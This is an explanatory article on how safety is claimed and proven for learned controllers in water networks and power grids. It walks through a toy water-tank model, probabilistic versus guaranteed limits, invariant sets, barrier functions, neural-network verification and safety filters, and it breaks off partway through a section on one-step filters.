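# Proven guarantees and statistical safety evidence for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

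## What does it mean to call a learned controller safe?

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that reads measurements from a physical plant and chooses what its pumps, valves or inverters do next. An algorithm fits the rule by trial and error, mostly in a simulator, adjusting it to improve a performance score. Researchers are developing such controllers for power grids, water networks, energy plants and data-centre cooling, where crossing a physical limit can damage equipment or leave a town short of water. Their papers often describe the result as safe. The basis for that claim may be a proof, a set of test runs with few violations, or only a training procedure that penalised violations.

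The controller is one component of a control loop. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), all critical infrastructures contain programmable systems that monitor or steer physical equipment. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop*, taken from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), lists a loop's parts as sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves, breakers and motors, and the communication between them. The controller calculates its commands from the sensor readings and from set points, the values the plant is supposed to hold. Disturbances then shift the process, the sensors report the new state, and the cycle repeats.

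A learned controller can enter this loop at several places. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes controllers that tune an existing heating or ventilation loop, replace its regulator, work with a model-based optimiser, or only choose the set points. The physical loop stays the same in all four cases.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to fit the rule. In the account of Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an agent (the controller in training) observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's mapping from states to actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

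R = Σ γᵗ r(t), summed over the time steps t,

and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a water utility the reward might be the electricity bill with a minus sign. Nothing in that reward keeps water in the tank. The limit has to come in separately, as a constraint: a condition that the plant's state or the controller's action must respect.

### A water tank

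One small plant will serve as the example throughout. A tank must hold between 1 and 5 m of water. Each hour a pump adds u, which the controller sets anywhere from 0 to 0.6 m before it knows that hour's demand, and the town then draws off d, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 m. The level h therefore follows

h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t) − d(t).

A run is one simulated day, with a starting level followed by 24 hourly steps. The pump's range is also a constraint, but it is easy to satisfy because the controller can only choose settings within it. Keeping the level within its limits is harder because the next level depends on demand, which nobody controls. On an electricity distribution grid, the counterpart of the level is the voltage at each bus (a node of the network), which must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning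 with Transformer* (2022) gives this 5% fluctuation as what is usually allowed. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) points out that voltages outside the range may damage connected devices.

The tank example is simplified but plausible. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for the network of Randers, a Danish city of about 64,000 people, where two pumping stations supply three tanks. The lower limit on the water level is half full, to keep an emergency reserve, and the upper limits are 3 m and 2.8 m. The controller makes a decision once an hour and uses a 24-hour prediction horizon.

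A simulator is a program that computes how a plant responds to a controller's actions. For the toy tank, it is the single equation above. For real water networks, many utilities use EPANET, an open-source program that computes flows and pressures. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) combines EPANET with realistic demand profiles so researchers can train controllers on it. Power grids depend on simulators even more. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that learning on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management.

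The scenario distribution is the probability distribution from which a simulator draws the starting state, demands and faults for each test run. For the tank, one simple choice is to start every run at 3 m and draw each hour's demand independently, with every value from 0.1 to 0.5 m equally likely. Another choice could include heatwaves, when demand stays high all day. A controller can do well under one distribution and badly under the other, even though the equation is the same in both.

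### Three levels of safety

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety into three levels. Their formulas for robots also apply to a tank. For each limit j, they define a function c_j of the state x, action u and disturbance w at step k. The function is zero or negative as long as the limit holds. The tank has two of these functions, 1 − h for the lower limit and h − 5 for the upper.

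A crude controller that has learned nothing can illustrate how the levels differ. Every hour it runs the pump at 0.3 m, the middle of the demand range. The tank starts at 3 m.

At Level III, constraint satisfaction is guaranteed:

c_j(x_k, u_k, w_k) ≤ 0 for every step k from 0 to N and every limit j.

For the tank, the claim would be that for every sequence of hourly demands between 0.1 and 0.5 m, the level stays between 1 and 5 m for all 24 hours. A single run that meets the assumptions but breaks a limit refutes the claim, however rare that run is. With the crude controller, if demand is 0.5 m every hour, the level falls by 0.2 m an hour and is at 0.8 m after eleven hours, so the claim is false.

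Level II asks only that the constraint hold with probability p:

Pr(c_j(x_k, u_k, w_k) ≤ 0) ≥ p_j for every step k.

This formula applies to each step separately, so the probability of a violation over a whole run can be much higher. If every hour has a 1% chance of a violation, the share of days with at least one violation may be as low as 1%, when the bad hours all fall on the same days, or as high as 24%, when each falls on a different day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore requires the state to remain in the safe set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. An operator will usually want this whole-run guarantee, and the tank claim follows it: "In at least 99% of runs from the stated scenario distribution, the level stays between 1 and 5 m for all 24 hours."

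The claim that a controller is safe in at least 99% of runs is compatible with a single bad run, but ten bad runs in 100 would effectively refute it, because a controller that met that standard would produce that many less than once in a million such tests.

The 99% claim is true for the crude controller under the simple scenario distribution, and a short calculation proves it. Each hour the level changes by 0.3 − d, which is equally likely to be anything from −0.2 to 0.2 m and has a variance of 0.04/3. Over 24 independent hours the variances add up to 0.32. The level breaks a limit only if its accumulated change exceeds 2 m in either direction at some hour. A standard inequality for sums of this kind limits the probability of this to at most 2·exp(−2²/(2 × 0.32)), or about 0.4%.

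Level I is the weakest: the design encourages constraint satisfaction. Brunke and colleagues give two forms. In one, the limit may give way by some amount ε at a price,

c_j(x_k, u_k, w_k) ≤ ε_j, with ε_j ≥ 0 and a penalty on ε_j added to the cost,

and in the other, which constrained Markov decision processes use, only an expected total must stay within a budget D:

E( Σ c_j(x_k, u_k, w_k) ) ≤ D_j, summed over the run.

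For the tank, a claim of the first form would be "Training penalized the controller for every hour the level was outside 1 to 5 m." This claim describes the training, so no observation of the tank can contradict it. It would still be true if the tank ran dry every afternoon.

The budget form makes a claim about behaviour, namely that the level is outside its limits for at most 0.24 hours a day on average over runs. For this, c has to be 1 for each hour outside the limits and 0 for each hour inside. If c were h − 5, hours spent far below the upper limit would offset hours above it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts visits to unsafe states in this way. An average clearly above 0.24 hours over many runs would contradict the claim. But an average of exactly 0.24 could mean one bad hour on each of 24 days in 100, or twelve bad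 hours on each of two days in 100, which would affect a town very differently.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the same point with an experiment on a toy problem where one action brings both reward and damage. The best policy under a strict cap of 5 units of damage incurred exactly 5 in every episode. Under a limit on average damage, the best policy's totals varied widely between episodes.

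### The five parts of a claim

The tank claims above are long because each must specify five things: the limit, the model or plant it applies to, the conditions, how strongly the claim holds (always, with a stated probability, or on average), and for how long. The table breaks down the 99% claim for the crude controller and a published result for a controller of the Randers network. The Randers controller uses a model to plan ahead and is not learned, but the result has the same five parts.

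| Part | Crude tank controller | A result from Ürkmez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which limit | Level between 1 and 5 m | Levels between half full and 3 m or 2.8 m |
| In which model or plant | The one-equation simulator | A linear model fitted to EPANET data |
| Under which conditions | Start at 3 m; independent demands, evenly spread over 0.1 to 0.5 m | Random model errors from the "normal" set |
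| With what strength | In at least 99% of runs | No violations in one simulated sequence |
| For how long | 24 hours | 100 days, computed in ten-day blocks |

Changing one part of a safety claim can change whether it is true. Suppose the limit, the simulator and the duration stay the same, but one day in 20 is now a heatwave on which demand stays at 0.5 m. The crude controller then fails on at least 5% of days, so its 99% claim is false.

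The Randers results show the same thing on a larger scale. The controller in the table plans with slightly tightened limits to leave a safety margin. It had no violations under the "normal" model errors and 2,088 under the "extreme" ones. Yet the extreme case is also within the normal set, with both errors at their largest permitted values, in opposite directions, hour after hour. Random draws from the normal set could in principle produce that sequence but in practice never will. The zero in the table therefore supports a claim about typical errors, but not about every error in the set.

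The more robust controller that Ürkmez and colleagues propose had no violations even in the extreme setting. When they added demand errors of up to 10% of peak demand, it too had violations, with 17 in the middle, "challenging" setting and 2,068 in the extreme one, because the pumps no longer had the capacity to counteract the disturbances.

When a paper calls a controller "safe" without naming any of the five parts, the reader cannot tell which level it means, because published definitions differ. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never enters an unsafe set when it starts from a permitted state. Alshiekh and colleagues also require that a controller never break its limits, even while it is learning. Su and colleagues cite a looser definition from 2015, which requires only that a controller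 "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning or deployment. Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways to write the constraint in safe reinforcement learning, including limits on an average, on the probability of any violation in a run, and on every step.

The power-systems literature that Su and colleagues review covers the same range. One method has a guaranteed 100% safety rate, another has "near-zero" violations, and both count as safe reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues say that penalty functions and Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, can encourage constraint satisfaction but not guarantee it.

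Under the definitions in this literature, three engineers could describe the crude controller differently and all be right, given the simple scenario distribution. One could call it unsafe because a permitted sequence of demands takes the level below 1 m. Another could call it safe with 99% probability. A third could call it safe because it averages less than 0.1 hours a day outside its limits, within the budget of 0.24.

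### Strength is not evidence

The strength of a safety claim is part of what it asserts, and is separate from the evidence for believing it. Proofs are therefore not tied to claims of "never", or tests to claims about probability.

The 0.4% bound for the crude controller is a bound on a probability, proven without running the simulator. Brunke and colleagues likewise review learning methods that reach Level II through mathematical guarantees. Like any proof, such a guarantee depends on its premises, including its assumptions about chance. The proof of the 0.4% bound assumes that demands are independent, so it fails in a heatwave, when they are not.

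An engineer can also claim "never" with only tests as evidence. Since at most 0.4% of the crude controller's runs break a limit under the simple scenario distribution, a test of 100 independent runs has more than a two-in-three chance of finishing without a violation. A report could then truthfully state that the level never left its limits in testing, and a hurried reader would conclude that it never leaves them, although eleven hours of high demand would push it outside. The Level III claim may well be true of a better controller, but establishing it requires covering every permitted demand sequence, for instance with an invariant set, which is a range of levels from which some pump setting always keeps the tank inside that range.

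## What must be shown to prove that a limit will never be crossed?

A day's demand can unfold in infinitely many ways, so nobody can check the tank against each one. A proof that the level never leaves its limits instead covers only one hour, but starting from every state in a carefully chosen set. Choosing that set is most of the work.

### Why being inside the limits is not enough

Suppose the pump can change its setting by at most 0.1 m from one hour to the next. The level stands at 1.5 m, the pump has been off for the past hour, and demand is at its maximum of 0.5 m per hour. The pump can add at most 0.1 m in the first hour and 0.2 m in the second, so the level drops to 1.1 m and then to 0.8 m. No controller could have kept the level above the 1 m limit, even though it started half a metre above it.

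Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, separate such doomed states from safe ones with the viability kernel:

viability kernel = all states x from which at least one controller avoids failure at every future time.

A plant that leaves the kernel fails within finite time, so the kernel is the largest safe set. Massiani and colleagues define it for plants without disturbances, where the starting state and the controller determine the plant's whole future. The tank also has a demand that nobody controls, so the counterpart of the kernel is the largest invariant set, which is the largest set of states within which some controller can keep the tank whatever the demand is. A proof can also use a smaller invariant set, but it then covers fewer starting states.

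### The induction proof

Write f(x, u, w) for the next state, given the present state x, the action u and the disturbance w. To prove that a limit always holds, it is enough to find a set C with these properties:

- Every state in C respects the limit.
- The plant starts in C.
- For every state x in C there is an allowed action u such that, for every permitted disturbance w, f(x, u, w) is again in C.

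The rest of the proof is by induction. The plant starts in C, and from any state in C, some action keeps every possible next state in C. A controller that always takes such an action therefore keeps the plant in C, and so within the limit, at every step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) bases its account of hard guarantees on this argument. It counts an action as verified only if every state the action can lead to is safe and offers a verified action in turn. No unsafe action passes this check, though some safe ones may fail it.

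The order of the words "there is an action such that, for every disturbance" matters because the controller must set the pump before the demand is known. If the limits were only 0.3 m apart, at 1 and 1.3 m, a controller given the demand in advance could hold the level by pumping exactly that amount. Without that information, no single pump setting would keep the level within the limits for every demand, because the highest and lowest demands lead to levels 0.4 m apart.

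### The tank with a freely adjustable pump

If the pump can jump to any setting, the next level h + u − d is lowest when demand is 0.5 m and highest when it is 0.1 m. Staying between 1 and 5 m therefore requires

h + u − 0.5 ≥ 1 and h + u − 0.1 ≤ 5, or 1.5 − h ≤ u ≤ 5.1 − h.

The pump delivers between 0 and 0.6 m. The safe settings run from 0.5 to 0.6 m at a level of 1 m, and from 0 to 0.1 m at a level of 5 m. At every level in between, the lower bound is under 0.5 m, the upper bound is over 0.1 m, and the lower bound is below the upper one, so the pump always has a safe setting. The whole band from 1 to 5 m is therefore invariant, meaning that some controller can keep the tank within its limits forever, from any starting level in the band and for any permitted sequence of demands.

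The crude controller from the previous section, which always pumps 0.3 m, is not such a controller, because its setting is safe only at levels from 1.2 to 4.8 m. An invariant set shows that safe actions exist, but someone must still ensure that the controller takes them, either by correcting its actions at run time or by proving that it never chooses an unsafe one.

Now suppose demand can reach 0.7 m per hour. At that demand, the level falls by 0.1 m every hour even with the pump at full rate. If the demand continues, the level eventually leaves any set within the limits, including smaller sets restricted to higher levels. No invariant set exists within the limits, so no controller, however well trained, can guarantee that the level will never cross them.

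A claim that covers only a fixed period can still hold. Over 24 hours the unavoidable loss is at most 2.4 m, so a tank that starts the day at 3.4 m or higher can stay within its limit all day. A tank that starts at 3 m may be below its limit after 21 hours. When a run has a fixed end, Krasowski and colleagues require its last state to be safe but do not require that a further safe action exist.

### The tank with a slow pump

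With the slow pump, the level alone no longer determines what is safe. The state has to include the pump's last setting.

If the pump is stopped and demand is 0.5 m every hour, the controller raises the pump rate by 0.1 m each hour. The level falls by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 m before the pump catches up with demand, a total of 1.0 m, so it must start at 2.0 m or higher to stay within the lower limit. If the pump is at its full rate of 0.6 m and demand is only 0.1 m, the controller cuts the rate to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 m. The level rises by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 m before it stops rising, so it must start at 4.0 m or lower to stay within the upper limit. Repeating the calculation for the pump settings in between gives the whole set.

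| Pump setting in the last hour (m) | Lowest safe level (m) | Highest safe level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

This set of pairs is invariant. For example, if the level is 1.6 m after an hour with the pump at 0.1 m, the controller raises the pump to 0.2 m. The next level is then between 1.3 and 1.7 m, which the table allows for that setting. The controller has a similar move for every other pair in the table.

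If the level starts anywhere between 2.0 and 4.0 m, the tank is safe whatever the pump has been doing. But that range is not invariant, because a tank at 2.0 m with a stopped pump can drop to 1.6 m in the next hour. The drop is harmless because the pump is already speeding up by then. An engineer who left the pump's setting out of the state could not account for this and might conclude that no proof exists.

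### Barrier functions

Pencil and paper are enough for a tank. For a plant with many variables an invariant set is hard to write down, and engineers often describe it with a control barrier function. This is a function B(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. In discrete time, the condition is that for every state with B(x) ≥ 0 there is an allowed action u such that, for every permitted disturbance w,

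B(f(x, u, w)) ≥ (1 − γ) B(x), where γ is a fixed number with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If a plant starts with B ≥ 0 and the controller always takes such an action, then after k steps B is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. The set where B ≥ 0 is therefore invariant, and if it lies within the limits, this proves that they can hold forever. γ caps how fast the plant may approach the edge of this set. With γ = 0.5, B may fall by at most half in one step.

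For the tank with the free pump, one barrier function for each limit will do: h − 1 and 5 − h. The conditions become

u ≥ 0.5 − γ(h − 1) and u ≤ 0.1 + γ(5 − h).

With γ = 1, these are the safe settings found above. With γ = 0.5, the controller has to start pumping once the level is below 2 m, rather than 1.5 m as with γ = 1. With γ = 0.1, the two bounds coincide at every level, so at 3 m the only permitted setting is 0.3 m. With any smaller γ, no setting is permitted, although the pump could satisfy each condition separately. Anyone who combines barrier functions therefore has to prove that a single action satisfies all of them.

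Much of the literature works in continuous time. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use the standard form, in which some action must satisfy

dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

at every state in the set, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under that action and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Here too, the permitted speed of approach shrinks to zero at the edge.

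With the slow pump, h − 1 is no longer a valid barrier function. When the water level is 1.1 m and the pump has just spent an hour at 0.1 m, h − 1 is still positive, but the tank needs 0.4 m of water and the pump can deliver only 0.2 m. A valid function has to depend on the pump's setting as well as the level. One example is the level minus the lowest safe level for that setting, taken from the table. Power grids have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) points out that an operator's command affects frequency and voltage only through a chain of other controllers on the generators. The paper's barrier condition therefore also involves higher derivatives of B.

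Engineers can train a neural network to serve as the barrier function B, but the result is only a candidate until somebody proves the inequality at every state in the set. Vertovec and colleagues call this proof the main computational bottleneck, one that requires more computation as the network and the number of state variables grow. Albustami and colleagues criticise earlier power-system work that only tested its learned barrier functions.

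### Verifying a finished network

The other route starts from a trained controller and asks whether its own choices keep the plant safe. A network of two neurons is enough to show how this works. Each neuron computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a common building block, and the pump setting is

u = ReLU(3.3 − h) − ReLU(2.7 − h).

This controller pumps 0.6 m when the level is below 2.7 m, nothing when it is above 3.3 m, and 3.3 − h at a level h in between. Its weights were chosen by hand, but many trained networks have the same form with far more neurons. With the free pump, the task is to prove that the next level is between 1 and 5 m for every current level in that range and every demand between 0.1 and 0.5 m.

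The simplest method computes the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.3 and the second's between 0 and 1.7, so the setting lies between −1.7 and 2.3 m and the next level between −1.2 and 7.2 m. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful, because they include cases where the first neuron responds to a low level while the second responds to a high one, which cannot happen.

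Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain a program that avoids this by keeping every bound as a linear function of the state. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number m, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

For the tank, a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives

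0.675 + 0.425h ≤ next level ≤ 2.775 + 0.425h.

The next level then lies between 1.1 and 4.9 m over the whole band, which completes the proof that this controller never takes the tank outside its limits. The bounds depend on the slopes chosen, so the program can also search for good ones. A slope of 0 for the first neuron, for example, would have given a lower bound of −1.2 m again.

When straight-line bounds are not tight enough, the program cuts the set of states into pieces and bounds each one separately, a method called branch and bound. For the two-neuron controller, 40 pieces of 0.1 m would let even the simple range method succeed. But 40 pieces per variable means 1,600 pieces for two tanks and about 2.6 million for four. Li and colleagues save time by splitting only the undecided pieces and processing tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. The program also searches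 for a counterexample. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An "unknown" result is not evidence that the controller is dangerous, but it means the program has not proven that the controller will stay within the limit.

Reachability analysis applies the same bounds at every step. It computes a set that contains every possible state after one hour, uses that set to compute the next one, and repeats this to the end of the run, so any looseness in the bounds accumulates. From a start at 3 m, the two-neuron controller keeps the level between 2.8 and 3.2 m at every later hour, but the simple range method gives 2.8 to 3.2 m after one hour, 2.4 to 3.6 m after two, 1.6 to 4.4 m after three and 0 to 6 m after four. The controller would therefore fail this analysis within four hours even though it is safe.

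If a controller cannot pass verification, its designers can try to repair it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) explains that this is hard because the decision that needs changing may lie several steps before the violation, as with the slow pump. Designers can also include the verifier's bounds in the network's training objective. Li and colleagues report that, in a test on a simulated quadrotor, a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

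### How far the methods reach on power grids

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) verifies networks that predict a grid's cheapest operating point from its loads, for grids of 57 to 793 buses. It lets every load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and computes an upper bound on the violations across that range. It compares ordinary training with training that also penalises the verifier's worst-case bounds. The table shows the results for the networks that predict bus voltages, each with three hidden layers. Violations are measured as the distance by which a voltage lies outside its limits, in per unit (pu).

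| Grid | Neurons per layer | Time limit of the search | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, worst-case training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

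Worst-case training cut the ceiling on the largest grid by a factor of about 150 and took 28 hours, compared with 20 for ordinary training. But the remaining ceiling of 0.35 pu is more than three times the width of the usual voltage band, 0.95 to 1.05 pu. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, meaning that they computed a ceiling for each one. Only a ceiling of zero proves that a limit holds, and they reached that in a few cases, such as the line flows on the 57-bus grid.

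The true worst case on the 793-bus grid lies between the 0.05 pu seen in tests and the proven ceiling of 0.35 pu. Giraud and colleagues attribute much of the ceiling's looseness to the time limits and the straight-line enclosures. Their check supports this, because the ceilings for the voltage networks stayed large even when they shrank the range of loads to almost nothing.

Even a ceiling of zero would leave two gaps. The verified voltages are predictions, and on the largest grid the loads they imply match the real loads at individual buses only to about 85% on average. The networks also choose one operating point at a time, so the result does not cover how the grid moves from one point to the next.

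Albustami and colleagues do account for the grid's dynamics. They combine a barrier-function filter, which corrects the commands of an existing controller, with a reachability analysis of the whole loop. They report certified safety for a bounded class of forecast errors on two standard test grids, the small Kundur two-area system and the IEEE 39-bus system. They say earlier reachability studies of power systems covered up to about 30 buses and did not include such a filter. The closed-loop proofs are therefore for much smaller grids than the 793-bus grid of Giraud and colleagues.

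Some researchers extrapolate from small grids to larger ones. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) formally verifies a learned stability certificate on small grids, only tests it on medium-sized ones, and concludes from this that a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized grids "can be almost assured". That inference may be reasonable, since the certificate uses the same networks at every size, but it is not a proof for the grids that were only tested.

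### What every such proof assumes

All of these proofs are about a model. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predicted behaviour includes everything the real plant can do that matters for safety. Whether a model meets that standard is a question for measurements on the plant. The proof itself can only state what it relies on:

- The dynamics. The tank equation has no leak, and a leak of more than 0.1 m an hour would defeat even a full pump when demand is at its maximum. The equation also covers only the levels on the hour. If the town draws most of its water in the first ten minutes, the level could dip below 1 m and recover before the next reading. Albustami and colleagues assume smooth equations and exclude the moments when limiters or switches act, although real grids contain both.
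- The disturbance bounds. The tank proof holds for demands up to 0.5 m. A large fire could push demand to 0.7 m, where no invariant set exists. Albustami and colleagues also need bounds on how fast the disturbances change.
- The measurements. Suppose the level is 1.0 m but the sensor shows 1.1 m. A controller that picks the lowest setting it believes safe will pump 0.4 m, and a demand of 0.5 m takes the level to 0.9 m. A sound proof has to cover every level that is consistent with the reading.
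- The actuators. A worn pump that delivers at most 0.45 m an hour cannot keep up with a demand of 0.5 m, and a pump that changes speed slowly needs the smaller set in the table above.
- The code. A verifier usually analyses the network as a mathematical formula, while the plant runs a compiled program with rounded numbers. The proof carries over only if that program computes the same settings, up to an error that the proof allows for, and sends them on time. A bug in the verifier could also produce a false "verified".

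## How does a safety filter hold a learned controller to proven limits, and when does it fail?

A safety filter checks each action a trained network proposes and passes only verified ones to the plant. Engineers then have to prove that the filter enforces the safety limits, and the filter is usually much simpler than the network.

### What the filter does with an unsafe command

For the tank with the freely adjustable pump, the safe settings lie between 1.5 − h and 5.1 − h, so at a level h of 1.2 m they run from 0.3 m to the pump's maximum of 0.6 m. If the network outputs 0.1 m and demand is 0.5 m, the level would fall to 0.8 m, so the filter has to stop that command. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this: action replacement, action projection and action masking.

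In action replacement, the filter replaces the command with a verified one. The replacement can come from a backup controller already proven safe, such as the two-neuron controller from the previous section, which at 1.2 m pumps 0.6 m. The filter can also pick a setting at random from the safe range, here 0.3 to 0.6 m.

In action projection, the filter looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. For a plant in state x and a proposed action u, it solves

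minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² over all allowed actions ũ, subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

where s collects the safety conditions. This is the form used by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, who also assume that the safe actions form a convex set, so that there is only one closest action. For the tank, the problem is to minimise ½(ũ − 0.1)² with ũ between 0.3 and 0.6, and the answer is 0.3 m. A single pump needs no solver because the filter can simply raise the command to the nearest end of the range. With several pumps or generators that affect each other, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

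Action masking removes the unsafe options before the network chooses. Suppose the pump has seven settings, from 0 to 0.6 m in steps of 0.1 m, and the network assigns a probability to each. The mask sets the probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

new probability of a = old probability of a / total old probability of all safe settings.

If the network gives the four safe settings probabilities of 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, the mask rescales these to 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the whole action range to fit the safe range. At 1.2 m, this turns a command u into 0.3 + 0.5u, so 0.1 m becomes 0.35 m, and 0.4 m becomes 0.5 m even though it was already safe. Their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. A single pump doesn't need the common centre, but the safe actions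 of several coupled pumps rarely form a box, and a box that fits inside the safe set leaves out some safe actions.

All three methods keep the tank within its limits, but they lead to different levels. If demand is at its maximum, the backup controller's setting of 0.6 m brings the level to 1.3 m, where settings from 0.2 m upwards are safe. The projected setting of 0.3 m brings it to exactly 1.0 m, where only settings from 0.5 to 0.6 m are safe. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their experiments that projection puts the action on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step.

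### The guarantee does not depend on the network

The induction proof uses only the fact that every command leaving the tank's filter lies between 1.5 − h and 5.1 − h. It therefore holds for a well-trained network, a network with random weights, or a pump operator who chooses commands at random. It also holds during training, when the algorithm tries random commands. The filtered controller may waste electricity, but it cannot take the water level in the model tank outside 1 to 5 m.

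The guarantee covers the network and filter together, so it no longer holds without the filter. The network may have come to depend heavily on the filter. In one experiment by Krasowski and colleagues, the filter still altered 86% of a fully trained controller's actions.

Those experiments compared the three methods on two standard control problems, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO), with ten training runs each. On each problem, all the filters used the same invariant set.

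No filtered controller violated a limit during or after training. Without a filter, violations continued in both problems even after training had converged. In the quadrotor's test flights, unfiltered controllers had mean violation rates of 0.94 with continuous PPO, 0.95 with TD3 and 0.96 with SAC. Discrete PPO had no violations in its test flights even without a filter, but only the filtered controllers had a proof that they would stay within the limits beyond the flights tested. Since the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the proof assumes, the filtered flights mainly checked that the code was correct. They could not show whether a real quadrotor behaves as the model assumes.

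Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the best average performance across the five algorithms, and it intervened less often than projection or masking. With TD3, however, masking scored best.

Krasowski and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter acted. On average, this gave the best performance and the fewest interventions. The table shows some of the quadrotor results. Rewards are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

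| Algorithm and filter | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty | Steps altered, no penalty | Steps altered, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous PPO, projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | 47% | 44% |
| Continuous PPO, backup controller | −0.27 | −0.31 | 27% | 8% |
| Discrete PPO, projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | 46% | 2% |
| Discrete PPO, backup controller | −0.34 | −0.19 | 41% | 1% |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | 26% | 26% |
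| TD3, backup controller | −0.26 | −0.20 | 5% | 5% |

The penalty trains the network to avoid commands that the filter would reject. The penalty has no effect on the guarantee, which held in every row with and without it.

### Why projection can slow down learning

At 1.2 m, projection changes commands of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m to 0.3 m. The tank's behavior and the network's reward are then the same for all three commands, so the data don't show that 0.2 m was closer to being safe than 0. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and study how it affects two ways of training with a projection filter.

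One way to train with the filter is to treat it as part of the environment. The network outputs a command and receives a reward, with no information about what the filter did to the command. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the total reward of each command, and the training algorithm shifts the commands in the direction that raises this prediction. A perfect critic would predict the same value for commands of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m, which would give the algorithm no direction. In practice, the critic's errors often leave enough slope for training to continue.

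The other way is to make the filter the last layer of the network, so that the training algorithm calculates the derivative of the filtered command with respect to the original one. Below 0.3 m, that derivative is exactly zero, no matter how good the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is in the environment or inside the network. They also show that some algorithms that choose actions at random, such as A2C, make identical updates in both set-ups. The set-ups differ for algorithms like TD3, which learn a single command for each state. In tests, TD3 did about equally well both ways on a pendulum, but it did clearly better with the filter in the environment on a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy management. Several training runs failed to converge with the filter inside the network.

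Penalising the distance between the proposed and projected commands largely fixed this. On each of the four tasks, at least one improved version with the filter inside the network then matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment. But training took 3 to 12 times as long. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a project that cannot try several weights may see smaller gains. Where the filter sits does not affect safety, because the same filter determines the final command in both versions.

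### Looking only one step ahead

A filter's protection depends on how it defines a safe action. Checking that the next state respects the limits is not enough with the slow pump, which can change by at most 0.1 m per hour.

Suppose the tank is at 2.1 m, the pump is stopped, and the network's command is to leave it off. At maximum demand the level will drop to 1.6 m in the next hour, which is above the limit, so a one-step filter accepts the command. If demand stays at its maximum, the pump can add at most 0.1 m in the second hour. Even with the pump delivering that much, the level falls to 1.2 m, which is still above the limit, so the filter accepts this command too. In the third hour the pump can add at most 0.2 m, so the level falls to at best 0.9 m, which is below the limit.

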